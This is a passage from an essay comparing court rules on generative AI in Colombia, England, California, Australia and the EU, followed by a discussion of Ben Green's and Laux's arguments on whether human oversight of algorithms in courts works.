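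The Constitutional Court also ordered the council to issue guidance on generative AI within four months. The council later produced it with UNESCO, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. In 2026, Colombia's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had filed legal material invented by AI, as El Cronista's *Es oficial, la Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados* reports.

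### UNESCO, England and California

UNESCO published the final version of its guidelines for using AI in courts in December 2025, with fifteen principles that include transparency, accountability and human oversight (Daily Sun, *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts*, 2025). The guidelines also cover auditability, the ability to trace later what a system did (CADE, *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*). They aren't binding, so they matter mainly when a country turns them into binding rules. Paraguay's Supreme Court did so with UNESCO's help, and its regulation requires disclosure when AI influences a case (Digital Watch, *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*).

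In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. They should check AI output before relying on it and keep private information out of public chatbots. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge can't verify independently. But judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so they needn't disclose that they used AI. The guidance sets no penalty of its own. A party who suspects a mistake has to appeal, and may not know what errors to look for.

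Under California's Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, every state court that allows generative AI had to have a policy on its use by December of that year. Under these policies, users must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors, and must not enter confidential information into public systems. A court has to disclose its use of AI only when a work it gives the public consists entirely of AI output, so a person rewriting one paragraph would remove the duty.

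The rule covers court staff in all their work, but judges only when they aren't deciding cases. A separate standard for judges' use of AI in deciding cases recommends, but doesn't require, that they verify what AI produces and consider disclosing its use. Drafting rulings with Learned Hand falls under this weaker standard, which is consistent with Los Angeles judges not having to tell the parties they use it.

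### Australia's family court

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *FCFCOA Practice Direction*, issued on 29 May 2026, is the only rule in this comparison written specifically for a court that handles family cases. It applies to parties, lawyers, experts and other court users, but not to judges or the court's own tools.

Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare court documents must check the facts and confirm that each case exists and supports the point it is cited for. They can't leave these checks to another AI tool, or assume that a paid product is reliable. They also need to check quotations, which should catch faults like the invented quotations in *Oberoi v Douglas*.

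A witness's sworn statement must be based on their own knowledge and written in their own words. Social workers who rely on AI summaries would have the same difficulty with this rule as with the declaration proposed for civil cases.

Only expert witnesses have to disclose AI use without being asked. Everyone else must be ready to say whether they used AI, which tool they used and how they checked its output. The New York judge in *Matter of Weber* went further by requiring lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it. Disclosure on request means people don't have to declare every spelling correction, but it depends on the other side or the judge having a reason to ask, such as the leftover Copilot comments in the Cornwall care case.

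The court can disregard the material, order the user to pay costs or another penalty, or refer them to a regulator. It needs to take particular care before disregarding evidence in a parenting case. If a mother uses a chatbot to write a muddled statement about real violence, ignoring the whole statement would punish her carelessness but could also put her child in danger.

The practice direction also forbids using AI to commit family violence or abuse the court process. Accuracy checks can miss such misuse. A controlling former partner could use a chatbot to produce a new application every week, and each one might be accurate.

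| Rule | Whom it covers | When they must disclose AI use | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | From December 2027, when a high-risk system helps decide a person's case | Fines, though each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
| T-323, Colombia | Judges and court staff | Whenever AI helps with a decision | An invalid decision if AI replaced the judge |
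| English guidance | Judges | No general duty | No penalty in the guidance |
| California's Rule 10.430 | Court staff, and judges outside their deciding role | When a public work consists entirely of AI output | No penalty in the rule |
| Australian practice direction | Parties, lawyers, experts and other court users | Experts always, others on request | Material disregarded, costs, another penalty or referral |

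The clearest penalties apply to people who appear before judges, rather than to judges. This is partly justified because punishing judges for their reasoning could threaten their independence, and because parties can appeal, although an appeal is a poor remedy for undisclosed AI use.

### Explaining an output and giving reasons

A judge has to give reasons for her decision whether or not she used software. Explaining the software's output is a separate task, and doing one doesn't replace the other.

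Suppose a tool proposes maintenance of 1,400 a month. It took 28% of the father's income, which it calculated as 5,000 because it counted a bonus of 500 twice. An explanation of this calculation lets the father show that the figure should have been 1,260. The judge's reasons need to explain separately why he should pay 28% and why the court believes his payslips.

The judge might also write convincing reasons for awarding 1,400 without mentioning the tool. She could refer accurately to the child's needs and the father's ability to pay, and her reasons would be adequate on their face. But the father would not know that she had anchored on a starting figure from a wrong calculation.

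Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A good judgment already explains the main elements. To explain the system's role, a court that used a language model could say which documents it gave the model, what it asked for, and what the judge changed. This would be more useful than asking the model to generate an explanation of its output.

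A reasonable defence of the English approach is that judges have never had to publish their clerks' notes, and parties can test the reasons in the judgment. Testing the reasons can expose a false fact or a bad argument, but it is much less effective when an AI summary has left something out, because the missing fact won't appear in the reasons either. If the parties knew that AI had summarised the evidence, they could check the summary for gaps. A duty to disclose AI use in summarising evidence and drafting reasoning would allow this without covering grammar checks.

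### Does human oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who has run experiments on algorithmic advice, makes the most serious objection to all these rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

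Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and their overrides often make decisions worse. The policies then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by saying that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for a choice the agency and the developer made.

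He wants the agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public should then be able to review this justification and approve or reject it. He doesn't propose to let algorithms decide alone.

One reply is that Green's evidence doesn't cover every kind of review. In Allegheny County, screeners noticed many scores that were too low, and in Dane County the judge seems to have done better than the score alone would have. People can sometimes oversee a tool well, particularly when they have information it lacks. But neither example shows that reviewers catch most errors.

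Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider or court can't satisfy it merely by putting a person in the process, and a tool that nobody can oversee would break the law. This answers part of Green's objection, but they also describe how hard automation bias is to prove, which suggests that enforcement will be rare.

Laux makes a more practical proposal in an earlier article, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He argues that institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and design checks accordingly. For example, several people could share the decision, and overseers could serve limited terms and have to justify what they do. This would be expensive for a family court with one overworked judge per case, but a small outside panel could still review a sample of AI-assisted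 decisions.

Green's approach would be fairly easy to apply to probate calculations. Suppose a court will accept wrong shares in at most 3% of estates, and its tool gets 10% wrong. Even if reviewers never change a correct result, they must catch at least 70% of the errors. If they change 1% of the correct results, they must catch about 79%. The court could test its officials on files with known answers and refuse to adopt the tool if they fell short.

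A parenting case has no such answer key. Before giving judges AI summaries, the court could still test whether they notice when a summary leaves out a police report or misquotes a child. If most judges missed these errors, it wouldn't be enough to tell parents that a judge makes the final decision.
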